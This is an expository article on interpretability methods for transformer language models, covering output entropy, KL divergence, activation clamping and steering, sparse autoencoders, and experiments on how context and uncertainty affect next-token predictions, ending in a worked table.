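# Output entropy and activation clamping as tools for analysing transformer language models

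## The forward pass, entropy and clamping

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Chatbots and coding agents write one token at a time. The model computes the probabilities, a program uses them to pick a token, and the model runs again on the text with that token added. The forward pass is the computation that turns the text into probabilities, and activations are the intermediate numbers it produces.

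Anyone who has a model's weights can read all of its activations, but there are a great many of them and most have no obvious meaning. Two tools make the computation easier to study. Output entropy is a single number that measures how spread out the final probabilities are. In clamping, a researcher overwrites a chosen activation with another value, runs the rest of the forward pass, and compares the result with an ordinary run.

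### One prompt through GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by today's standards, but it has the same kinds of parts as its successors, and researchers still experiment on it. TransformerLens is an open-source library that exposes a model's activations, and its tutorial, the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, includes the example sentence "The cat sat on the mat."

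A tokeniser splits the sentence into seven tokens and puts a start marker in front, so the prompt occupies eight positions. Each token has an integer label: "The" is 464 and the full stop is 13. Spaces and capitals count, so "the" with a space before it is a different token, number 262. The model has a table with one row of 768 numbers for each of its 50,257 tokens. It looks up the row for each token and adds a vector that encodes the token's position.

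The eight resulting vectors are the start of the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this stream as a running sum in which every layer reads the vector at each position, computes something from it, and adds the result back. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, each consisting of an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

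Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block in GPT-2 Small has twelve heads that work in parallel. Within a head, learned matrices turn the stream at each position into a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 64 numbers. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key at every position up to and including i, and divides each result by 8 (the square root of 64). Softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head averages the values using those weights, and another matrix maps the average back to 768 numbers, which the block adds to the stream at position i.

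Attention heads use information only from the current and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this fact to choose where to search for a mechanism. The model predicts the next token from the last position, which is the full stop in the example.

The MLP processes each position separately. In GPT-2 Small, it has 3,072 neurons per layer. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input weights and applies a non-linear function to get its activation, a single number. The activation scales the neuron's output vector, which is then added to the residual stream. Because the output vector is fixed, the neuron's direct contribution at any position depends only on its activation, which makes neurons convenient to clamp.

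The model normalises the stream vector before each block reads it, and once more at the end. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Llama 2 and many other models skip the subtraction. Because of the division, a component that adds a very long vector to the stream shrinks every other component's share of the normalised vector.

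Finally, the unembedding matrix turns the normalised vector at the last position into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. A gap of 1.30 makes one token about 3.7 times as likely as another. GPT-2 Small adds the same offsets to its logits for every prompt, and TransformerLens reports a gap of this size between the offsets for "John" and "Mary". After "The cat sat on the mat.", the model gives a probability of 11.98% to the token " The" (with a leading space) and divides the rest among the other 50,256 tokens.

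### Output entropy and its relatives

Output entropy is the Shannon entropy of this distribution:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose a model has a three-token vocabulary and assigns the tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The first token contributes 0.90 × 0.152 = 0.137 bits and each of the others contributes 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.216 bits, so the entropy is 0.57 bits. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. The maximum is log₂ of the vocabulary size, which is about 15.6 bits for GPT-2.

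Entropy depends on the whole distribution, so a single probability constrains it only loosely. If one token has a probability of 11.98%, the entropy can be anywhere from 0.53 bits (if a single other token takes all the rest) to 14.3 bits (if the rest is spread evenly). Entropy also measures uncertainty over tokens rather than meanings. Tokens with equivalent meanings compete for probability, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, so a model that splits its prediction equally between "big" and "large" has one bit of entropy even if the meaning is not in doubt.

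Several related quantities appear in the same papers, and it is easy to take one for another.

| Quantity | What it needs | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | One predicted distribution p | −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ | 0.57 bits for (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Surprisal | p and the token that came next | −log₂ p(token) | 3.06 bits for a token at 11.98% |
| Cross-entropy | A text and the model's prediction at each position | Mean surprisal of the text's tokens | 6.01 bits per token for GPT-2 Small on one paragraph |
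| Perplexity | The cross-entropy | 2 to the power of the cross-entropy in bits | 64 for the same paragraph |
| KL divergence | Two distributions, p and q | Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ) | 3.54 bits from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) |

The paragraph in the third and fourth rows comes from TransformerLens, which gives the loss as 4.1653. This loss is calculated with natural logarithms, as in most software, so dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits.

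Entropy, unlike surprisal and cross-entropy, can be computed without knowing which token actually came next. This makes it a convenient measure of a model's confidence, but it cannot show whether that confidence was justified. If the model above gives 0.90 to the first token and the second one occurs, the entropy is 0.57 bits and the surprisal is 4.32 bits. Over many predictions, the average surprisal matches the average entropy when tokens occur at the rates the model predicted. A persistent gap between the two averages is evidence of poor calibration, meaning that the model's confidence does not match how often it is right.

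KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are equal. The order matters: from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) it is 0.53 bits, and in the other direction 0.74. The last row of the table shows why entropy cannot stand in for it. The two distributions there have exactly the same entropy, yet the model has changed its mind about the most likely token. Anyone who wants to know a model's context sensitivity, which is how much the next-token distribution changes when the preceding text changes, needs KL divergence or something like it. (The entropy formula also works partway through the network, if one applies the unembedding early.)

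### Overwriting an activation

Clamping an activation means holding it at a chosen value, or within a chosen range, while the model recomputes everything downstream. Papers also call this operation ablation, patching or intervention, among other names. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it as setting some activations to new values and letting the effects propagate forward. Because the forward pass runs in one direction, a clamp can affect only later computations at the same position and at the positions after it.

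The TransformerLens notebook gives a simple example of clamping. The library lets a user attach a function to any activation. When the forward pass reaches that activation, the function receives its current value and returns a replacement. In the example, the function sets the value vectors of one first-layer attention head to zero at all 33 positions of a sentence about language processing. Cross-entropy on the sentence rises from 5.77 to 5.94 bits per token, which raises perplexity from 54.5 to 61.4. The model's predictions on that sentence therefore depended slightly on the head, but the experiment doesn't show what the head contributed.

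The term "clamping" is older than language models. In 1947 Kenneth Cole and George Marmont began the work on squid nerve fibres that led to the voltage clamp, a circuit that holds the voltage across a cell membrane at a set level so that the experimenter can measure the currents. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, used "clamped" for units of a neural network that the environment forces into particular states. These units represented the network's input, while the hidden units were left free. Interpretability researchers mostly leave the input alone and clamp internal activations instead. It is unclear whether they took the word from either field.

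### What to clamp, and where

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) suggests starting with a coarse target, the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then narrowing to the output of a single head or MLP, or further to individual neurons. An attention pattern can also be a target. Holding it fixed keeps the head's weighting of each position the same, but the content it copies from those positions can still change.

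A target can also be a direction in activation space. For a unit vector v and an activation vector h, the projection of h onto v is the dot product p = v·h, which measures how much of v the activation contains. Replacing h with h + (c − p)v sets the projection to c and leaves the components of h perpendicular to v unchanged.

Many of the directions that researchers clamp come from sparse autoencoders. These are based on the hypothesis that a model represents recognisable concepts as directions, and that it represents far more concepts than the activation vector has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to separate these directions. Its encoder maps an activation vector to a much longer list of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector as a sum of fixed directions weighted by those numbers. Training penalises both the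 reconstruction error and the total of the numbers in the list, which pushes the autoencoder to explain each vector with few directions. Each entry in the list, together with its direction, is called a feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens.

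Because the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature by splitting the activation into the reconstruction and the remaining error, changing only that feature inside the reconstruction, and adding the error back unaltered. They did this at every token position. Other experiments change only one position at a time, which can show where the model holds a piece of information. An example from TransformerLens uses two prompts in which John and Mary have gone to a store together and one of them hands over a bottle of milk. Each prompt stops just before the recipient's name. The next word should be "John" in the first prompt, where Mary gives the milk, and "Mary" in the second, which differs only in that John gives it.

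GPT-2 Small favours "John" over "Mary" by 4.28 logits after the first prompt and favours "Mary" by 2.74 after the second. The experiment runs the second prompt repeatedly, each time overwriting the residual stream at one layer and one position with its value from the first. In the early layers, this matters only at the position of the name that differs between the prompts. Heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) then copy the information to the final position, and in later layers only overwriting the final position restores the preference for "John".

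### What value to use

Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that it is an arbitrary one: there is no reason to expect that zero is a neutral state for a component. Mean clamping uses the average over a reference text instead. For a neuron in the last layer the arithmetic is short. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write the new final vector as

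x + (n̄ − n)w

where n is the neuron's activation, n̄ its mean and w its output vector. The change in the stream is large only where the neuron was far from its average.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean clamping deletes what varies in a component's output across the reference text and preserves what is constant. If every reference sentence is in English, any signal that the text is English survives the clamp. The choice of reference text therefore affects what the clamp removes.

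The same holds when the replacement comes from another input. To find how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest copying activations from "The Louvre is in", which isolates the parts of the model that process the landmark. Copying from an Italian version would isolate the parts that track the language. The direction of copying also matters. Putting activations from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether the original activations were necessary for the behaviour. Putting the originals into the altered run, as in the John and Mary example, tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can disagree when either of two heads can do a job alone, because restoring one head brings the behaviour back but corrupting one changes nothing.

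*The Hydra Effect* distinguishes mean clamping, which replaces an activation with its average, from resampling, which runs the model with many real replacement activations and averages the effects. A neuron that is at 0 on half of the reference tokens and at 10 on the other half has a mean of 5, a value it never takes, and downstream layers may respond to 5 differently from how they respond to either 0 or 10. Researchers have also tried random noise and the constant that increases the model's loss least. They disagree about which value gives the most faithful picture.

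Some experiments deliberately clamp features far beyond their ordinary values. Templeton and colleagues typically clamped features to between −10 and 10 times their highest observed activation. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum led the model to describe itself as the bridge. At around 100 times a feature's maximum, the output usually became nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. These settings test what a feature can make a model do, which is quite different from what the feature does on ordinary text.

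### Ranges, and how clamping differs from steering

Range clamping changes an activation only when it leaves a set range. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to a direction that separates a chatbot's default assistant persona from other characters. When the projection onto that direction falls below a threshold, the method raises it to the threshold. The threshold was the 25th percentile of the projections in a large set of the model's own responses. The paper calls this "activation capping" even though the limit is a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) uses clearer terms, "cap" for an upper limit and "floor" for a lower one.

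They also set both beside the more common technique of adding a steering vector, which shifts every activation by the same amount along a direction. The difference shows up when the projections vary from token to token. Take three tokens with projections of 1, 4 and 9:

| Operation | Rule | 1 becomes | 4 becomes | 9 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 4 | p → 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cap at 4 | p → min(p, 4) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
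| Floor at 4 | p → max(p, 4) | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Add −2 | p → p − 2 | −1 | 2 | 7 |

Addition preserves the differences between tokens, so later layers can still use them. Clamping to a fixed value removes those differences at that point in the network, and any later computation that relied on them must change or get the information from elsewhere. A cap or floor falls between the two. It leaves most activations unchanged if the threshold is far enough out, which is why Meek and colleagues prefer it for altering a model's behaviour with few side effects. However, later layers can write to the same direction again, which may be one reason why *The Assistant Axis* needed to act on several layers at once to get a useful effect.

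Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. It can be computed from one ordinary run, but it doesn't show which part of the network produced that spread. Clamping shows what depends on a given activation, because the clamp is the only change made to the ordinary run. Researchers often combine the two by clamping an activation and recording the change in output entropy. This can miss a change in which output the model favours. For example, a clamp that moved a prediction from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) would change the model's answer but leave the entropy at 0.57 bits.

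## What follows from the mathematics alone

Some facts about entropy hold for any model that ends in a softmax. They can be derived without running an experiment, and they limit what certain experimental results can show.

### Scaling the logits

Suppose that a program multiplies every logit by the same positive number β before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(βzᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ)

The reciprocal, 1/β, is the temperature setting that many users of language models can adjust. Because β is positive, the tokens keep their order. The effect on entropy takes a few lines, which *Let it Calm* (2025) writes out in full. With natural logarithms, log pᵢ = βzᵢ − log Z, and putting this into the definition of entropy gives

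H = log Z − β E[z]

where E[z] is the average logit, weighted by p. The derivative of log Z with respect to β is E[z], and the derivative of E[z] is Var(z), the variance of the logits under p. So

dH/dβ = E[z] − E[z] − β Var(z) = −β Var(z)

A variance is never negative, so a larger β always lowers the entropy, except when all the logits are equal and scaling does nothing.

If a three-token vocabulary has logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities round to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the entropy is 0.64 bits. Halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and raises the entropy to 1.20 bits. The ranking is the same, so a program that always picks the top token would pick the same one. Confidence can therefore change a lot without changing the program's choice, and some of the last-layer neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied work in roughly this way.

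Because the formula includes the variance, the same rescaling can also change entropy by very different amounts. Halving the logits 20, 2 and 0 leaves the entropy below 0.01 bits, because one token has almost all the probability both before and after. The size of an entropy change is therefore a poor guide to how much an intervention rescaled the logits, unless the model's initial confidence was similar across the prompts.

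According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), of all distributions with a given entropy, the rescaled one is the closest to the original in KL divergence. In the example above, the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one is 0.23 bits, so any change that takes the entropy from 0.64 to 1.20 bits must move the distribution by at least that much. The paper also proves that rescaling is the only linear operation on the logits that never changes the top token, apart from adding the same amount to every logit. This result covers only operations that preserve the top token for all possible logits, so a clamp that preserves it on a few thousand test prompts could still be doing something other than rescaling.

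These results concern one prediction at a time. Programs usually apply the temperature separately at each token, and Mattei and Loureiro show that a higher temperature can then make whole texts less varied. Their example is a text of two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.51 after a 1, but only 0.01 after a 0. The entropy of the text is 1.55 bits at a temperature of 0.1 and 1.52 bits at 0.5. The lower temperature makes the first token more likely to be 1, and the second token is less predictable after a 1. It is unclear how often this happens in real models.

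### Equal entropy, different answers

Entropy depends on the probabilities but not on which tokens they belong to, so shuffling the probabilities among the tokens leaves it unchanged. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists this among entropy's desirable properties. When entropy is used to measure context sensitivity, however, it cannot detect the effect of a context change that only reassigns the same probabilities to different tokens.

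Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with probabilities of 0.90 for "Paris" and 0.05 each for "Rome" and "Oslo". If an opening sentence about the tower's move to Rome swaps the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome", the entropy stays the same, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is 3.54 bits. A researcher who recorded only entropy might conclude that the opening sentence had no effect, even though it changed the model's most likely answer.

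The mismatch grows as the model becomes more confident. If the favoured token has probability 0.98 and the other two have 0.01 each, switching which token is favoured leaves the entropy at 0.16 bits, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is 6.42 bits. Averaging over prompts can also hide changes. If a context raises entropy on half of the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest, its average effect is zero.

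A change in entropy proves that the distribution changed, and the result about rescaling gives a minimum for the size of that change. If the entropy stays the same, the distribution may or may not have changed.

### What context does on average

There is an exact relationship between context and entropy, but it is a statement about averages. Let Y be the next token and C the context, both random. The mutual information between them is

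I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the prediction averaged over contexts, and H(Y|C) is the average entropy of the predictions made with each context. Mutual information is never negative, so context lowers entropy on average or leaves it alone. A particular context can still raise it.

In a hypothetical set of travel reports, each report is followed by the question "Did the flight leave on time?" In 80% of them the weather is fair and the probability of "Yes" is 0.95. In the other 20% there is fog and the probability is 0.50. All entries below except the shares and probabilities are in bits.

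| Context | Share | P("Yes") | Entropy | Fall in entropy | KL divergence to the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair weather | 80% | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Fog | 20% | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.42 | 0.53 |
| Weighted average | | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Without the weather, the prediction is 0.86 and its entropy is 0.58 bits. Fog raises the entropy by 0.42 bits, but it is also the more informative context in the sense that it moves the prediction further. The last two columns have the same average, which is the mutual information, but they rank the reports differently.

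Neuroscientists met this problem when they tried to measure how much information a single stimulus gives about a neuron's response. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (Bezzi, 2018) compares four measures, including the two in the table. KL divergence is the only way to divide mutual information among stimuli that never gives a negative share. The fall in entropy can be negative, but unlike KL divergence, it adds up correctly when a stimulus has several features. In Bezzi's example, a neuron fires only when a rat is at one place on a track. If the firing rate there varies enough, that place is the least informative position on the track when measured by the fall in entropy.

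Real models also produce such cases. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, calculated which tokens a model would accept at each position of a prompt, first given the rest of the prompt and then given the model's response as well. Adding the response almost always lowered the entropy. One exception was the word "police" in a prompt to Llama 3.2 1B Instruct that began "The police officer walked into the room". Including the response broadened the distribution over possible words at that position, and the model gave "customs" and "security" higher probability than "police".

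### Predictions that fit no joint distribution

The mutual information identity assumes a single joint distribution over contexts and next tokens, in which the prediction without context equals the average of the predictions with context. A language model produces the prediction without context by running a separate forward pass on a shorter text, not by calculating that average, and its architecture does not guarantee that the two are equal.

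Suppose the model, given the flight question with no report, assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.86. The entropy without context is then 0.29 bits, and the average entropy with context is still 0.43. Context appears to raise entropy by 0.14 bits on average, which is impossible under any joint distribution. The average KL divergence from the same baseline is 0.24 bits instead of 0.16. Scores based on mutual information can therefore differ even in sign, depending on whether researchers calculate them from the average reduction in entropy or the average KL divergence, which should be equal.

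*CONTESTS* (2024) gives a more extreme toy case, a text of two words that are each "y" or "n". In one set of estimates, the second word is "y" with probability 0.9, and the first word is "y" with probability 0.9 if the second is "y", so both are "y" with probability 0.81. When the estimates are made in the other order, starting with the first word, both probabilities are 0.1, so the same event has a probability of 0.01.

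A left-to-right model defines one consistent distribution over whole texts, because its next-token probabilities multiply together. In that distribution, a question at the start of a text is a different event from the same question after a paragraph whose words are unknown, so deleting a paragraph is not equivalent to treating it as unknown. Shilpika and colleagues avoid this problem for a missing token by putting each token of the vocabulary in the gap and summing the resulting predictions. They weight each prediction by the probability of the inserted token given the words on both sides, using Bayes' rule. For GPT-2, this requires 50,257 versions of the prompt for a single missing token. Doing the same for a missing paragraph is infeasible, so most experiments delete the context and accept the mismatch.

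*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) states a related condition for prompts that list examples from one source. If the model generates further examples itself, its prediction averaged over all the examples it could generate should equal its prediction without them. A Bayesian learner meets this condition when the order of the examples doesn't matter, because examples it generates itself give it no new information about the source on average.

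Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the consistency of seven frontier models by asking each for the probability of a claim and, in separate calls, for the probabilities needed to calculate it from a hidden factor, such as whether a news source was careful or careless. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Potash asked each question in three wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting inconsistency, and detected lasting inconsistency in four models. It was small in GPT-6.1 Sol and larger in Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro. All seven models did well when the prompt stated every number and the problem was a plain calculation. Potash used probabilities that the models stated after reasoning, so the results provide little direct evidence about next-token distributions,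 but they suggest that consistency is worth checking for each model and type of question.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

A prediction can be spread out because many continuations are valid or because the model lacks the information to choose between them. The first is usually called aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

The standard way to separate them uses an ensemble, which is a set of M models trained separately on the same task. If p̄ is the average of their predictions, then

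H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

where I is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model. This is the identity from the flight example with models in place of contexts, and I is again an average KL divergence, from each model's prediction to p̄. The usual reading takes the average entropy as ambiguity and the mutual information as ignorance.

If two models each give heads a probability of 0.5, their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, all from the average entropy term. If one model instead assigns 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and its entropy is still 1 bit, but 0.92 bits are now mutual information. That share comes from the models' disagreement, which shows that they are missing something.

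A single forward pass produces one distribution, so there is no disagreement between predictions to measure. Training doesn't make that distribution show whether uncertainty comes from chance or from missing knowledge. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) compares a fair coin with a coin that is biased in a direction the model cannot detect. If both directions are equally common, the prediction that minimises cross-entropy is 0.5 for every coin. That prediction is perfectly calibrated in both cases, and because it is the same in both, no function of it, including entropy, can distinguish the two coins. The same problem arises with more than two options. A model that can name eight desert animals and gives each a probability of 1/8 has an entropy of 3 bits, and so does a model that spreads its prediction evenly over eight cities when only one is correct. *Why Don't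 You Know?* (2026) uses the desert question to make this point, and cites measurements in which the top answer's probability fell as the number of valid answers rose, while the valid answers' combined probability stayed stable.

The limit applies to the output of one pass, and further passes can reveal more. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) trained a model of about 100 million parameters on yes-or-no questions, some with fixed answers and some with random ones. When the prompt contained only the question, the model gave "yes" and "no" about the same probability for both types. The probabilities differed between the types when the prompt already included the question with an answer, because copying an earlier answer helps only if the question has a fixed answer.

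Johnson and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement. They train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, with one answer given as input when it predicts the other. If a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, a first flip of heads raises the prediction for the next flip from 0.5 to 0.82. Multiplying this increase by the original probability gives 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, which is exactly the variance of the coin's true probability around the model's original prediction. For a fair coin, the first flip doesn't change the prediction, so the result is zero. The method needs a calibrated model of pairs and training data with two independent answers to each question, which ordinary text rarely has.

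Ensembles also have problems. Wimmer and colleagues accept the equation but dispute calling its two terms ambiguity and ignorance. If the models' probabilities for heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a common way to represent knowing nothing, the equation assigns 0.72 bits to ambiguity and only 0.28 to ignorance. Johnson and colleagues add that the members of an ensemble can all converge on the same wrong answer, in which case the measured ignorance is almost zero. Ensembles also require a lot of computation, and according to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), nobody has a practical way to estimate the mutual information term for networks as large as language models.

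*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that needs less computation. It uses one model and varies the prompt by clarifying an unclear question in several ways. The equation is the same, but its two terms swap labels. Disagreement between answers to the clarified versions now indicates that the question was ambiguous, and the entropy that remains after clarification counts as ignorance. The meaning of each term therefore depends on the averaging, so a paper that reports "epistemic uncertainty" has to state what it averaged over.

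### Several wordings for one meaning

Synonyms such as "big" and "large" raise entropy even when the meaning is certain, and a formula gives the amount. If each possible token has a definite meaning, the entropy splits exactly:

H(token) = H(meaning) + H(token | meaning)

Suppose a model answers "Is the shop open?" with "Yes", "yes", "Yeah" and "Yep" with probability 0.24 each and "No" with probability 0.04. The output entropy is 2.16 bits. Only 0.24 bits of this concern whether the shop is open, and the other 1.92 come from the choice between four ways of agreeing. One remedy is semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy.

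Entropy at the first token of an answer can also understate the model's uncertainty, because different answers may begin with the same token. If a model will write either "New York" or "New Delhi" with equal probability, the next-token entropy is zero before "New" and one bit after it.

Wording is a particular problem when researchers compare entropy across prompts. Adding "Answer Yes or No" to the question about the shop could cut the entropy from 2.16 to 0.24 bits without giving the model any information about the shop.

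## Experiments that change the prompt and measure entropy

In the simplest experiments on context, a researcher edits the text before some point, runs the unchanged model again and compares the next-token distributions. This requires only the model's output probabilities and directly measures how sensitive its predictions are to context.

### Longer contexts

In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next character of a text. He took his results to suggest that extra context stopped helping after about 100 characters. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) gave language models the same task with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, or nearly 20,000 characters.

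They used OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they trained themselves, which accepts only 2,048 tokens. In their main test, they used 30,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. At each position the model predicted the next token from everything before it, and the researchers averaged output entropy and surprisal over the passages. They call output entropy "conditional entropy". They call surprisal "code length" because it is the number of bits that a compression program using the model's probabilities would need for the next token.

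On web text, the average code length kept falling up to the longest contexts in all four models. The models differed considerably below 100 characters of context, but three of them gave almost identical values beyond 1,000. Poems had longer code lengths, which seemed to level off as the context grew. It is unclear whether this reflects poetry itself or how much of it the models saw in training. When Scheibner and colleagues tested their own model at intervals during training, its predictions from short contexts soon stopped improving, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly.

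The average fell for two reasons, which contributed about equally. Most predictions became slightly less uncertain, and a growing number of tokens became almost perfectly predictable, with entropy near zero. Scheibner and colleagues call the second effect "emergent certainty". They found no sign that rules of spelling or grammar produce it at short range. A small fall in average entropy can therefore come from a large change in a few predictions.

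One explanation for the slow decline is that a long context gradually reveals what kind of text the model is processing. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) formalises this idea by treating the text as evidence about the unknown grammar that generated it, and fits the resulting formula to the published curves. The fit is weak evidence for the theory because a wide range of values for one of the constants fits equally well.

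### When entropy matches code length

At long contexts, average entropy and average code length were nearly equal in three of the four models. In Qwen3 8B the entropy was consistently lower, so that model was overconfident. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested the base versions of Qwen3, which have had no training after pretraining. On average, the probability these models assigned to their top token was within one percentage point of how often that token was correct. Scheibner and colleagues describe their Qwen3 8B as having had further training, which may explain the difference, but the two groups also used different texts.

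A model's average entropy can match its average surprisal even when the model has not found the true entropy of the text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that a text alternates between A and B, and the model always gives each letter a probability of 0.5. Its entropy and surprisal are both 1 bit at every position, so the averages match. But the previous letter determines the next one, so the true conditional entropy is zero.

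For any calibrated model, with context X, next token Y and prediction q,

average entropy = H(Y|X) + I(Y;X|q)

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The second is the information about the next token that the context contains but the prediction does not reflect. In the example, this is the whole bit. The averages can also match in a poorly calibrated model if it is overconfident on some tokens and underconfident on others.

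Code length supports a firmer conclusion, because average code length is never below the true conditional entropy, however bad the model. But this upper bound can fall without the true value falling, so Scheibner and colleagues looked for long-range structure without a model, by counting pairs of characters at each separation. In C4, they found small but significant correlations between characters thousands of positions apart.

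### Disagreement between models

In the experiment on web text, a longer context also means a later position in the passage. If the later parts of web pages are easier to predict, some of the decline is due to position rather than the amount of context. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the target tokens fixed and changing only how much of the preceding text the model receives.

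The experiment used 128 passages from 77 books, with 128 target tokens in each, and repeatedly doubled the context limit, up to 2,048 tokens for three families of models (Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi) and 32,768 for Qwen. It measured how much the predictions of similar models differed for the same token. In the first three families, the similar models came from separate training runs of the same design. The Qwen comparison paired models of similar size from two generations, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

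Their main measure, called geometric spread, starts by averaging the log probabilities of the S models and rescaling the result so that the probabilities sum to one. If this pooled distribution is g, then

spread = (1/S) Σₛ KL(g ‖ qₛ)

where qₛ is the prediction of model s. (They then multiply by S/(S − 1) to correct for the small number of models.) The spread is zero when all the models make the same prediction, however uncertain that prediction is. Two models that both assign 0.5 to "yes" have an entropy of 1 bit each and a spread of zero. If one assigns 0.9 and the other 0.1, each has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, but the spread before correction is 0.74 bits.

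Disagreement fell substantially over roughly the first 16 tokens of context and then changed little. In the three Qwen pairs, each further doubling of the context lowered the spread by only 0.0016 to 0.0027 bits per token, a total of less than 0.03 bits between 32 and 32,768 tokens. In the largest DataDecide model trained on C4, the spread rose by about 0.006 bits per doubling. The mutual information term of the ensemble equation behaved similarly.

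Together with the steady fall in entropy on web text, this suggests that long contexts make models more certain but do little to resolve their remaining disagreements. The comparison is loose because the texts and most of the models differ.

### Single tokens of a prompt

Shortening the context shows how much a model uses the text as a whole. Shilpika and colleagues wanted to find out which words matter, so they used their distributions over the tokens that could fill each position of a prompt. They call the entropy of such a distribution contextual entropy. It measures how tightly the rest of the text constrains that position.

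Take the prompt "The old dog barked" and the response "at the postman", and suppose that only three words could follow "The old". The calculation for the position of "dog" has four steps:

1. Read the model's next-token probabilities after "The old".
2. Put each candidate in the gap and read the probability that the rest of the prompt follows.
3. Multiply the two probabilities for each candidate, and divide by the total so that the results sum to one. The entropy of this distribution is the prompt-only contextual entropy.
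4. Multiply again by the probability of the response after each version of the prompt, and rescale. This gives the contextual entropy with the response included.

| Word in the gap | After "The old" | Probability of "barked" | Given the rest of the prompt | Probability of the response | Given the response too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| cat | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
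| man | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.57 | | 0.59 | | 0.18 |

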